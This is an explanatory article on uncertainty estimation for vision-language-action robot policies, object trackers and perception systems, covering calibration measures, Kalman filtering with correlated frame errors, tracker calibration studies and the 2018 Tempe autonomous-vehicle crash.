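# Uncertainty Estimation in Video, Audio and Robot Perception

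## What a machine's confidence means and how it is checked

Uncertainty estimation is the branch of machine learning that adds a number or a set of alternatives to a model's output to show how far to trust it. Most research on it deals with a single input and a single answer, such as one photograph and one label. Cameras, microphones and robots instead produce streams of data in which each moment resembles the one before. A robot's movements also affect what its sensors record next.

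Suppose a household robot facing a cluttered table receives the request "bring me the mug," and its software contains the number 0.9. That number could be the probability of at least six different events.

| Event | What would make it true | When anyone can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Object's label | The thing beside the kettle is a mug | As soon as a person checks the image |
| Position | The handle lies within a centimetre of the estimate | On measuring, or when the gripper closes |
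| Next command | A skilled operator would give the same motor command | Only with an operator's demonstration to compare |
| Task success | The mug reaches the person unbroken | At the end of the attempt |
| Meaning of the request | The person wanted this mug and no other | When someone asks, or complains |
| Future of the scene | The stacked plates stay up while the arm passes | A second or two later |

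A confidence of 0.9 can be right for the label but far too high for the whole task. If label, position and grasp are each right 90% of the time, independently, all three are right only 73% of the time. Checking a stated probability therefore requires first knowing which event it refers to. Ordinary forecasts have the same problem. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) remark in a footnote to *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that it is arguably unclear what a 50% chance of rain tomorrow means.

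### Calibration and its measures

Fix the event, and write Y = 1 if it happens and Y = 0 if it does not. Write C for the confidence that the model outputs. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency:

P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c, for every c between 0 and 1.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual illustration: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should turn out right. They add that perfect calibration is out of reach in practice, and that no finite sample suffices even to compute it, because confidence varies continuously and few predictions share exactly the same value. Researchers therefore sort predictions into groups ("bins") of similar confidence and compare, within each bin, the average confidence with the share of correct answers. A plot of accuracy against confidence is a reliability diagram,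 and a calibrated model follows its diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the plot into one number, the average gap weighted by bin size:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the number of predictions and Bₘ is the m-th bin. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) divided 500 simulated robot trials per set of tasks into 12 bins with equal numbers of trials. Because papers choose bins differently, small differences between their ECE figures mean little.

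Two other measures are common in the literature. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5.

A small example shows why one measure is not enough. Suppose a robot tries to fetch a mug ten times and succeeds seven times. Predictor A outputs 0.7 before every attempt, whatever the camera shows. All ten predictions fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so A is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which attempts to stop. Predictor B outputs 0.8 before each success and 0.2 before each failure. B is less well calibrated, because the observed success rates for those two outputs are 1 and 0, so each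 output is off by 0.2. But halting the robot whenever B's output fell below 0.5 would have prevented all three failures without stopping any of the successful attempts.

| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor A (always 0.7) | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Predictor B (0.8 or 0.2) | 0.20 | 0.04 | 1.0 |

ECE alone would favour A. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, make the same point about constant predictors and explain it by splitting the Brier score in two. Let η be the observed frequency of success among cases that share a stated confidence. Then

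Brier score = E[(C − η)²] + E[η(1 − η)].

The first term measures miscalibration, and the second is small when the confidence values separate successes from failures. Predictor A scores 0 + 0.21 and predictor B scores 0.04 + 0. An engineer can repair B by relabelling its 0.8 as nearly 1 and its 0.2 as nearly 0. A gives every case the same confidence, so relabelling it would still not separate successes from failures. When Francis-Meretzki and colleagues plotted the constant predictor beside trained predictors of robot success, several of the trained ones barely improved on it.

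AUROC has the opposite weakness. If B had output 0.51 before successes and 0.50 before failures, its AUROC would still be 1.0, though neither number would be a good probability estimate. Many papers add the negative log-likelihood when rare, confident mistakes are the concern. Zollo and Zemel note that when a model predicts success with confidence c and the result is a failure, the Brier penalty is c², which never exceeds 1, while the log-likelihood penalty is −log(1 − c), which grows without limit as c approaches 1.

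### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A prediction of 0.5 can reflect randomness or a lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili might give each answer a probability of 0.5, but a dictionary would settle the second question. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from sources such as noise or several equally plausible outcomes, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the difference may not matter to a system that has to answer immediately. It matters when the system can decline to answer, wait or gather more information, and a robot can often do all of these.

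The most common way of putting numbers on the split uses Shannon entropy, H, which measures how spread out a distribution is: 0 bits for a certain outcome, 1 bit for a fair coin. Suppose that the training data leave several versions of a model plausible, each with its own parameters θ and its own prediction for the outcome y. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, use the decomposition for robot actions, and in words it runs:

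total entropy (of the averaged prediction) − expected entropy (of the individual versions) = mutual information between y and θ.

The expected entropy represents aleatoric uncertainty because, according to *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022), it is the uncertainty that would remain if we knew the true parameters. The mutual information represents epistemic uncertainty, as it measures how much seeing the outcome would reveal about which version is right. Suppose two versions classify an object as a mug or a bowl. If both give each option a probability of 0.5, the total and expected entropy are each 1 bit and the mutual information is 0, as with the coin. If one version is certain the object is a mug and the other is certain it is a bowl, the average probability is still 0.5 and the total entropy is still 1 bit, but each version has zero entropy, so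 the mutual information is 1 bit.

Researchers disagree more about the labels than about the arithmetic. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which two classes overlap when the data have one feature but separate when a second is added, so the "irreducible" uncertainty disappears. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) concludes more generally that noise in one model can be structure in a richer one. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes two schools that disagree about the error left over when a straight line is fitted to data from a curve. One school calls this error aleatoric because no straight line can remove it, while the other rejects that label because a better choice of model would remove it.

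A robot can sometimes remove uncertainty by moving, even when more training data would not help. If a cereal box hides a mug's handle, a million more training images would not reveal which way that handle points, so the uncertainty is aleatoric by the usual definition. Yet moving the camera twenty centimetres to the left would remove it. Anyone who calls an uncertainty irreducible should therefore specify what stays fixed: the model class, the available inputs or the viewpoint.

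Bickford Smith and colleagues go further in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024). They argue that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are used for too many concepts, because papers have defined epistemic uncertainty by density, by information and by variance, which are different quantities. They also object that the entropy terms only estimate what would remain after unlimited data, and can be highly inaccurate. For example, if every version of the model makes the same mistake with the same confidence, the mutual information is zero and does not reveal the mistake.

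Their alternative defines uncertainty as the loss one still expects after choosing the action with the lowest expected loss under one's current beliefs. If the task is to name a single position and the loss is squared distance, the best answer is the mean and the remaining loss is the variance. If the task is to report a probability distribution and the loss is logarithmic, the best answer is the belief itself and the remaining loss is its entropy. A gripper controller and an object classifier may therefore need different measures of uncertainty for the same scene. This approach is persuasive for robots, which always have a decision to make, but it requires a loss function that engineers often cannot write down. The older terms are still in general use and do little harm as long as one says what would count as more data.

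### Where the numbers come from

A model's own output probabilities provide a confidence estimate with the least computation. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, zₖ for each label, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1: exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The formula doesn't ensure that these numbers match how often the labels are correct. Guo and colleagues trained networks on image and document datasets and found ECE values typically between 4% and 10%, with larger values on some harder tasks. Deeper and wider networks tended to be worse calibrated. The researchers' explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can lower the loss further only by raising confidence. In one run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while calibration got worse. According to Zollo and Zemel, a later paper by Minderer and colleagues,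 *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), found that more accurate networks are generally better calibrated, though calibration on data unlike the training data remains a problem.

An ensemble consists of several models trained for the same task, usually from different random starting points. Engineers average the models' predictions and treat their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. The models serve as the plausible versions needed for the entropy decomposition above. An ensemble requires training and running several models, which is a serious burden when each has billions of parameters. Models trained on the same data can also make the same mistakes, and in that case their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

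Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar effect from one network. Dropout randomly switches off units in a network during training. If engineers leave it on after training and run the same input repeatedly, each run uses a slightly different network, and the spread of the outputs is the uncertainty estimate. This avoids training several networks but still requires many runs per input, and the runs differ only in ways that dropout can produce.

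Models that generate text can also generate a statement of confidence, such as "I am 80% sure". This statement is produced like any other text, so only comparison with outcomes can show whether answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Zollo and Zemel list this approach among the methods for language models, along with sampling many answers and measuring how well they agree in meaning. Neither method carries over easily to robots. Current robot policies, they write, lack a text interface robust enough for questions about confidence, and a robot cannot try twenty physical trajectories to see whether they agree.

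Whatever the source, engineers can correct miscalibrated numbers afterwards using held-out cases. Platt scaling replaces a score z with σ(az + b), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, and picks a and b to minimise the negative log-likelihood on those cases. Temperature scaling, which is simpler, divides all logits by one number T before the softmax. With two labels and logits of 4 and 1, the leading label gets 0.95 at T = 1 and 0.82 at T = 2. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) notes that the best T usually exceeds 1, because deep classifiers are commonly overconfident. Temperature scaling does not change the order of the labels, so accuracy stays the same. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues used it to cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26%. A far more flexible correction, with a full matrix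 of parameters, overfitted the held-out images and raised the ECE to 25.49%. All these corrections assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the held-out ones.

Conformal prediction outputs a set of answers instead of a single number, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the true answer. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the standard version, split conformal prediction.

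1. Set aside n labelled cases that the model never saw in training, and choose an error rate α.
2. Give each case a score that is high when the model was badly wrong, for instance one minus the probability it gave to the true label.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, rounding up. Call it q̂.
4. For a new input, output every label whose score is at most q̂.

With n = 500 and α = 0.1, the rank is 451. If the score at that rank is 0.85, the set for a new image contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15, perhaps "mug" and "bowl". The chance that the set contains the true label is at least 1 − α and, if no scores are tied, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) expresses the same threshold as the (1 − α)(1 + 1/n) quantile of the scores and requires that the scoring rule not depend on the calibration cases.

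The guarantee holds for any model, even a bad one. If the scores are random noise, the sets still cover the truth 90% of the time, but only because they contain a large, arbitrary share of all labels. Coverage is also an average over cases. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, sets that always cover a group making up 90% of the population and never cover the other 10% satisfy a 90% guarantee. For a robot, the uncovered 10% could be the cluttered tables. Coverage also depends on which cases happen to be in the calibration set. With 1,000 calibration cases and a 90% target, actual coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%. The proof also needs exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the cases carries no information. Successive video frames violate this assumption, and guarantees that must hold throughout an episode, meaning one attempt at a task from start to finish, require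 additional methods.

### Models that see, read and move

Two kinds of model are common in this field. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video with text and produces text, so it can answer questions such as "is there a mug on the table?". A policy is a program that maps a robot's observations to its actions. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy, built on a VLM, that turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands. Many VLAs predict a short sequence of future commands, called an action chunk, in one step.

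VLAs produce those commands in different ways, which determines the kinds of confidence available. Some output tokens, the discrete units from which language models build text. OpenVLA, an openly available policy, uses one token for each of seven action dimensions, such as the rotation of the wrist or the opening of the gripper. Each token comes with a softmax probability, and Zollo and Zemel average the probabilities of the chosen tokens into a single confidence value. This value appears to measure confidence in the next command, and they test whether it also tracks the success of the task. In other token-based policies, the tokens correspond less directly to physical motion. UniVLA outputs four abstract codes, each from a list of 16, and a decoder turns them jointly into all the motor commands, so no single probability corresponds to the wrist or the gripper.

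Most recent general-purpose policies, according to Römer and colleagues, generate actions by flow matching. The policy starts from random numbers, one for each value in the action chunk. A neural network looks at these numbers, the camera images and the instruction, and outputs a velocity, which is the direction and speed in which to shift the numbers. The policy takes a small step, asks the network for a new velocity, and repeats until the noise has become an action:

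x(s + δ) = x(s) + v(x(s), observation) × δ, with s running from 0 to 1.

In training, engineers mix demonstrated actions with noise in varying proportions and teach the network the velocity that leads from the noise towards the demonstration. Different starting noise can lead to different actions, which is useful when a robot can grasp a mug equally well from the left or the right. But the procedure yields no token probabilities, so Francis-Meretzki and colleagues had to leave π₀, a widely used flow-matching policy, out of every comparison based on action probabilities. Confidence in such a policy has to be estimated in other ways, for example from its internal activations or from disagreement among several velocity networks. The spread of sampled actions is a poor measure of confidence, because two good ways to grasp a mug produce a wide spread even when the policy has learned both well.

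### From single images to streams

The definitions above carry over to video, sound and robot control, but four properties of streams make them harder to apply.

Errors across frames depend on one another. A classifier might mistake a bowl for a mug in 30% of images. If its errors in ten frames were independent, the chance of a mistake in all ten would be about six in a million. If the cause is a shadow that lies across the bowl in every frame, the chance is still 30%. A program that multiplies the frames' probabilities as if they were independent will report near-certainty from what is effectively one observation. For the same reason, a thousand frames of calibration data from ten videos are closer to ten independent cases than to a thousand.

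A camera samples at intervals and points one way at a time, and a video model may receive only a few frames from a long recording, so some events go unseen. The mug may have moved behind the cereal box, or it may have moved while the robot faced the sink. A classifier's probability for "mug" in the frames it received does not measure whether those frames contain the evidence needed to answer the question.

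An image classifier's answer can be checked immediately, but a robot makes hundreds of interdependent movements before anyone knows whether it has succeeded. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues address this delay with a sequential version of the Brier score, which compares the confidence at each step with the result of the whole episode. They also show why confidence in single actions can mislead. If human demonstrators open and close an empty gripper at random while the arm moves, a policy trained on their demonstrations will be uncertain about the gripper at moments when it has no effect on success.

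Actions also change what the robot observes next. The standard description is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the world has a state that the robot cannot see in full. Each action changes the state, and the new state produces the next observation. For example, a robot that pushes the cereal box aside may expose the mug's handle or knock the mug over. The probability of success therefore depends on the robot's policy and setting. Suppose engineers measure that a robot succeeds in 80% of the cases where it reports 0.8. If they then add a rule that makes it stop and look again below 0.9, they have changed the policy, and the old measurement no longer applies.

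## Estimating a changing scene from many similar frames

A robot that saw a mug a second ago and now sees only a cereal box still needs to estimate where the mug is. The standard estimate is a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden state of the scene, given everything the robot has observed and done so far. The state can include the mug's position, its speed and whether it is on the counter. The belief's probabilities describe the scene as it is now, including the parts that no camera covers.

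The recursive Bayes filter updates a belief one frame at a time, so the robot doesn't have to store old frames. Write x for the state, z for the measurement, a for the robot's last action and b for the belief. The filter first predicts how the state may have changed, then corrects the prediction with the new measurement:

predict: b⁻(xₜ) = Σ P(xₜ | xₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) b(xₜ₋₁), summed over all previous states

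correct: b(xₜ) = P(zₜ | xₜ) b⁻(xₜ) / (the sum of the same product over all states)

Suppose the mug is on the counter with probability 0.8 and in the sink with probability 0.2. Someone washing up moves it from the counter to the sink with probability 0.1 each second, so after one second the prediction step lowers the counter's probability to 0.72. The detector then reports a mug on the counter, which it does 90% of the time when the mug is there and 20% of the time when it is not, because a similar bowl is nearby. Multiplying each location's probability by the probability of this report gives 0.72 × 0.9 = 0.648 for the counter and 0.28 × 0.2 = 0.056 for the sink. Dividing the counter's product by the sum of the two raises its probability to 0.648 / 0.704 = 0.92.

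A second later, the same report raises the probability to 0.96, even if the bowl caused both reports, because P(zₜ | xₜ) assumes that each measurement is independent of the earlier ones given the state.

### The Kalman filter

When motion and measurement are linear and all the noise is Gaussian, the Bayes filter becomes the Kalman filter. An estimate m and a variance P then describe the belief about one coordinate. Let u be the expected movement, Q the variance added by unpredictable movement, and R the variance of the measurement error.

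predict: m⁻ = m + u and P⁻ = P + Q

correct: K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R), then m = m⁻ + K(z − m⁻) and P = (1 − K)P⁻

Take a mug sliding along the counter at about 5 cm per frame, with Q = 9 and R = 25.

| Step | Estimate (cm) | Variance | Standard deviation (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 16 | 4.0 |
| Predict | 105 | 25 | 5.0 |
| Correct with a measurement of 115 (K = 0.5) | 110 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Predict; the box hides the mug, so no correction | 115 | 21.5 | 4.6 |

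The uncertainty grows while the mug is out of sight, as it should, but the formula for the variance does not include the measured value. If the camera had reported 205 cm, the estimate would have jumped to 155 cm and the variance would still have been 12.5. A Kalman filter's variance depends on the values of Q and R that engineers supply, and on the assumption that the error in each frame is independent of the errors in other frames.

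### Thirty frames that are worth one

If the mug stands still, Q is zero and a filter with no prior information averages the frames. After n frames the variance of the estimate is R/n, so 30 frames reduce the standard deviation to 0.18 times that of a single frame. More frames justify more certainty here only if their errors are independent.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the correction for equally correlated results. It concerns drawing many answers from an AI model, but the algebra is the same for frames. Each of the n errors contributes its own variance, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes ρ times that variance, where ρ is the correlation between two errors. The average therefore has variance R[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n, as if it came from a smaller number of independent frames:

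n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 30 frames with ρ = 0.9, this gives 30 / 27.1, or about 1.1 independent frames. The true standard deviation is still 0.95 times that of a single frame. If one frame locates the mug with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the filter reports 1.8 cm when the true value is 9.5 cm. With Gaussian errors, the filter's 95% interval would contain the mug about 29% of the time. Recording for longer would barely help, because n_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, here 1.11.

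The correlation between frames often fades with time, and then recording for longer does help. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives the formula for that case. If neighbouring frames correlate at 0.9, frames two apart at 0.81 and so on, 30 frames are worth about 2.3 independent ones and 300 are worth about 16. A passing reflection behaves roughly like this, while a lamp that shines into the lens from a fixed place is closer to the case where correlation stays constant.

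Many causes of error persist across frames. *PEM* (2023), a model of perception errors for testing autonomous vehicles in simulation, includes distance, blind spots, occlusion and surface material among the causes of error. For example, lidar, which measures distance with laser light, works less well on dark surfaces. These conditions and the lighting change little in a thirtieth of a second. Errors caused by gaps in a detector's training data can last even longer. A detector trained without images of glass mugs may miss a glass mug from every angle.

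Some errors are intermittent. As *Failing to Learn* (2017) describes, detectors often lose an object from one frame to the next even when little has moved, and a tracker can keep following the object through the missed frames. Filtering helps with this kind of flicker, so ρ has to be measured on recordings where the true positions are known.

For safety, the length of a run of errors can matter more than the share of frames with an error. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example in which a tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. If misses were independent and occurred in 10% of frames, the probability of fourteen in a row would be 10⁻¹⁴, but if glare hides the car throughout one approach in a thousand, the probability is at least one in a thousand.

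Simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) support the concern. The duration of gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the frequency of detection did, and a vehicle with a low detection rate could still avoid a crash if its gaps were short. Duration also matters for phantom objects. In one scene from *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a phantom that lasted 24 frames and required mild braking of 1.46 m/s² had a disruption score of 17.5 m/s, while one that lasted 3 frames and required 6.4 m/s² scored 9.5 m/s.

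Engineers can account for the shared error by adding it to the state, for example as an unknown offset that changes slowly. The filter then estimates the offset along with the position. This requires a value for the correlation between successive errors. *Influence Diagrams for Robust Multi-Target Tracking* (2025) includes simulations in which the filter uses the wrong value, such as 0.9 when the true value is 0.95.

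Another approach keeps the shared error out of the averaging. *ModTrack* (Iyer, Roberts and Ayanian, 2026) tracks pedestrians with several cameras and splits each position error into an independent part and a part common to all the cameras, such as a mistake in the recorded camera positions. It averages the independent part across cameras, then adds the shared part back once. For one dataset, the paper sets the independent error at 30 cm per camera and the shared error at 17 cm. Seven cameras then give a standard deviation of 20 cm, whereas treating all the error as independent would give 13 cm. This prevents overconfidence when combining cameras but not when combining frames, because the Kalman update that follows treats the whole error as independent from frame to frame.

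### Testing whether a filter's uncertainty is right

Calibration for a tracker means that its errors are as large, on average, as its variances imply. The usual test is the normalised estimation error squared (NEES). In one dimension it is (true position − estimate)² / P, and its average is 1 if P is right. With several coordinates, P becomes a covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each coordinate and describes how their errors vary together. The formula becomes

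NEES = eᵀP⁻¹e, where e is the vector of errors,

and the average should equal the number of coordinates. *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) sets out the formal test: over N independent runs with L coordinates, N times the average NEES follows a chi-square distribution with NL degrees of freedom, which gives an interval of acceptable values. An average above the interval means that the filter is overconfident, and an average below it means that the filter is too cautious.

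For the 30 correlated frames, the average NEES would be 27.1 when it should be 1, so the test would immediately reveal the problem. But NEES requires the true positions, which a robot does not have during operation. The common substitute, which *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020) describes for online use, is the normalised innovation squared (NIS). It is the squared difference between each new measurement and the filter's prediction, divided by the variance the filter expects for that difference.

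When frames share errors, this substitute can indicate the opposite of the real problem. If the same shadow shifts the measurement in every frame by the same amount, each new measurement agrees closely with the last estimate. In the example above, the average NIS would be 0.1 when it should be 1, so a severely overconfident filter would look far too cautious. An engineer who then reduced R to bring the NIS up to 1 would make the overconfidence worse.

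### What a detector has to supply

A learned detector typically outputs a box, a label and a confidence score for each object. A tracker needs probabilities for at least three separate events: that the object belongs to the class, that the box lies within a certain distance of the true position, and that there is an object at all.

The confidence score covers only the class, and as *UTrack* (2024) points out, even a calibrated score doesn't give the variance of the box. Many trackers therefore use a fixed R. *Probabilistic 3D Multi-Object Tracking for Autonomous Driving* (2020) sets R once from the errors of training-set detections within two metres of a true object, which excludes the largest errors. *Deep LG-Track* (2025) raises R when the confidence score is low, which is a reasonable guess but uses class confidence as a proxy for uncertainty about position.

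A detector usually proposes many overlapping boxes for one object and discards all but the best. *UTrack* uses the variance of these proposals as the measurement noise. But the proposals all come from one image and one network, so a shift that affects them all does not increase their variance. In *UncertaintyTrack* (2024), the detector outputs a covariance for the corners of the box. Such covariances also need calibration, and *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) calibrates them before passing them to the Kalman filter as noise that varies from frame to frame.

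The probability that an object exists needs its own update. In the tracker of *Solgenia* (2025), an autonomous test boat, each track's existence probability falls a little at every prediction, because objects can leave the area, and changes again depending on whether a detection arrives. If r is the existence probability and d is the chance of detecting an object that is present, a missed detection changes r to r(1 − d) / (1 − rd). With r = 0.9 and d = 0.9, one miss lowers r to 0.47, two lower it to 0.08 and three to below 0.01. If a passing van hides the object, the true d is close to zero and r should barely change. A tracker that keeps d at 0.9 would treat three frames behind the same van as three separate pieces of evidence that the object is absent.

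### Matching detections to tracks

Before a tracker can correct an estimate, it has to decide which detection belongs to which object. This step, called data association, adds uncertainty that the Kalman equations leave out. Suppose two people pass each other, and the tracker gives one of them a probability of 0.6 of matching one detection and 0.4 of matching another a metre away. If the position error is 20 cm either way, the standard deviation accounting for both possible matches is √(0.2² + 0.6 × 0.4 × 1²), or 53 cm. A tracker that picks the likelier detection still reports 20 cm, even though it may have picked the wrong person. Some filters average over the possible matches or carry several forward, but the number of combinations grows quickly in a crowd.

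Trackers usually begin by using a gate to rule out implausible matches. The gate limits how far a detection may lie from the predicted position, and it should widen as the uncertainty grows. *UncertaintyTrack* attributes many identity switches to boxes that overlap too little with the right track, and some of those boxes overlapped well once enlarged by their estimated error.

*MotionSync* (2026) describes a gate that failed for another reason. Its limit was a fixed number of metres, tuned on data at 10 frames per second. At 2 frames per second the same manoeuvre covers five times the distance between frames, so the gate rejected correct matches, and the tracker scored 8.5 to 9.8 points below its baseline on a standard accuracy measure. Setting the limit relative to speed and elapsed time removed the deficit. *MotionSync* presents the frame-rate explanation as an inference, because no experiment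 varied the frame rate alone.

### How well calibrated recent trackers are

Iyer and colleagues tested *ModTrack* on WildTrack, a seven-camera recording of about 20 pedestrians at a time, and on MultiviewX, a synthetic scene with six cameras. The average NEES should be 2 for a position with two coordinates. They measured 0.46 on WildTrack and 0.38 on MultiviewX, so the tracker's estimated standard deviations were roughly twice as large as its errors. The two-sigma ellipses, which should contain 86.5% of the true positions, contained 98.6% and 99.6%.

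These figures cover only tracks within a metre of a real person, so they leave out lost people and large errors. The acceptance interval of 1.87 to 2.13 for WildTrack also assumes that the 879 matched positions are independent, though they come from 40 frames spanning 20 seconds. Even so, the deviation is large enough that the uncertainty estimates for matched tracks are probably too cautious.

In the follow-up *CalibTrack*, Roberts, Iyer and Ayanian (2026) trained a small network to replace the hand-made covariance rule. The network takes ten features of a detection, such as its estimated depth, box shape and confidence score, and outputs a covariance for the detection's position. The training loss combined the likelihood of the observed errors with penalties for a wrong average NEES and for wrong coverage. Using the same detections for every method, they compared the network with *ModTrack*'s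 rule, a rule that divides the variance by the confidence score, and *ModTrack*'s covariances multiplied by one constant. They tested on clean video and under six degraded conditions, including weather added by an image generator. The table gives averages over the degraded conditions, with NEES divided by the number of coordinates so that the ideal is 1.

| Covariance method | WildTrack NEES | WildTrack coverage | MultiviewX NEES | MultiviewX coverage |
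|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 86.5% | 1 | 86.5% |
| *ModTrack*'s rule | 0.86 | 89.8% | 0.59 | 92.6% |
| Confidence-scaled | 2.73 | 85.9% | 1.34 | 89.2% |
| One constant | 7.67 | 66.2% | 3.24 | 73.7% |
| *CalibTrack* | 1.58 | 85.0% | 1.03 | 87.8% |

The confidence-scaled rule on WildTrack shows why both coverage and average NEES are needed. Its coverage is nearly perfect, but the errors outside the ellipse are so large that its average NEES is almost three times what it should be. The single constant did worst. Roberts and colleagues fitted it using an average that left out extreme scores, which shrank every variance on WildTrack to about a ninth of its original value. For the fifth of detections with the lowest confidence, the unnormalised score then averaged 31 instead of the expected 2.

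Better calibration did not reliably improve tracking. On clean WildTrack video, *CalibTrack* had a better NEES than *ModTrack*'s rule (1.13 against 0.45) but a lower IDF1 with the same tracking filter (89.6 against 95.5). IDF1 scores how consistently a tracker keeps the same identity on the same person, out of 100. On degraded video, *CalibTrack* had the higher IDF1 (77.6 against 75.8). Tracking depends largely on which detections pass the gates, and oversized ellipses may help by keeping correct matches.

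The results under degraded conditions probably overstate how well all four methods perform, since Roberts and colleagues retrained the detector for each condition. A covariance also cannot replace a missing detection. With only two cameras left, *CalibTrack*'s IDF1 on clean WildTrack fell to 31.4.

3D occupancy prediction models divide the space around a vehicle into small cubes, called voxels, and estimate whether each is occupied and by what. An occupancy probability of 0.5 can mean that the voxel was visible to the cameras but the evidence was ambiguous, or that a lorry hid it completely. *VoxSAOR* (2026) surveys uncertainty estimation methods for these models, including ensembles, models that separate unobserved space from free space, and conformal prediction applied to depth errors.

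*OCCUQ* (2025) estimates each voxel's epistemic uncertainty from the density of training data near that voxel's features in the network's feature space. At a construction site, its uncertainty scores were high around traffic cones and rare signs, where the baseline models gave no warning. The scores are useful for flagging unfamiliar objects, but a density is not a probability of occupancy, and one scene is not enough to establish calibration. Errors are also correlated between neighbouring voxels, as they are between neighbouring frames, so a scene with a million voxels provides far fewer than a million independent tests.

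### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automated driving system was in control, with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), contains a timeline from the car's data.

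| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
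| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path |

The system detected her in good time and tracked her until the crash. But whenever her classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Instead it used the typical goal of the new class, so it predicted that an object classified as a vehicle or a bicycle would travel along its lane. An object classified as "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. The system never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

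By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could not avoid her without braking harder than the system's limits allowed. The software then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to guard against false alarms, before sounding an alert and planning a gradual slowdown.

The timeline fits a probabilistic description of the fault well, though the NTSB did not describe it that way. Her successive positions were evidence of sideways movement whether she was a vehicle, a bicycle or a pedestrian. Software that tracked a joint probability distribution over class and motion would have shifted probability between the classes and kept its velocity estimate. The actual software passed on one label at a time, and whenever the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, even though that evidence did not depend on the label. When the label was "other", the software made a definite prediction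 that she would not move, despite not knowing what she was.

The death had other causes besides this flaw. According to the NTSB, the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone, and Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when the object was reclassified and to consider that pedestrians may cross anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised system braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. The revised system included several changes, so the simulation does not isolate the effect of keeping the history.

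### Whether end-to-end models still need explicit beliefs

An end-to-end model is a single network that learns to map images to tracks, or even to driving commands. Its supporters can point to the Tempe crash, where information was lost at a hand-designed interface. A network that passes hundreds of internal features between stages does not have to reduce an ambiguous object to one label, and a network with memory can learn to keep whatever history improves its predictions.

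Roberts and colleagues accept that end-to-end trackers often perform strongly without explicit covariance. Iyer and colleagues' experiment with *ModTrack* also gives sceptics of explicit uncertainty some support, because IDF1 fell only from 95.5 to 95.0 when they replaced every detection's covariance with the same constant.

Other results from the same experiment support using explicit uncertainty. Weighting the cameras equally instead of by precision lowered IDF1 to 93.0, and grouping detections by a fixed radius lowered it to 92.8. *ModTrack* also came close to the best end-to-end trackers on WildTrack, so an explicit belief need not reduce accuracy much. Its tracking code also ran on car radar data after the researchers replaced the perception module and adjusted the settings.

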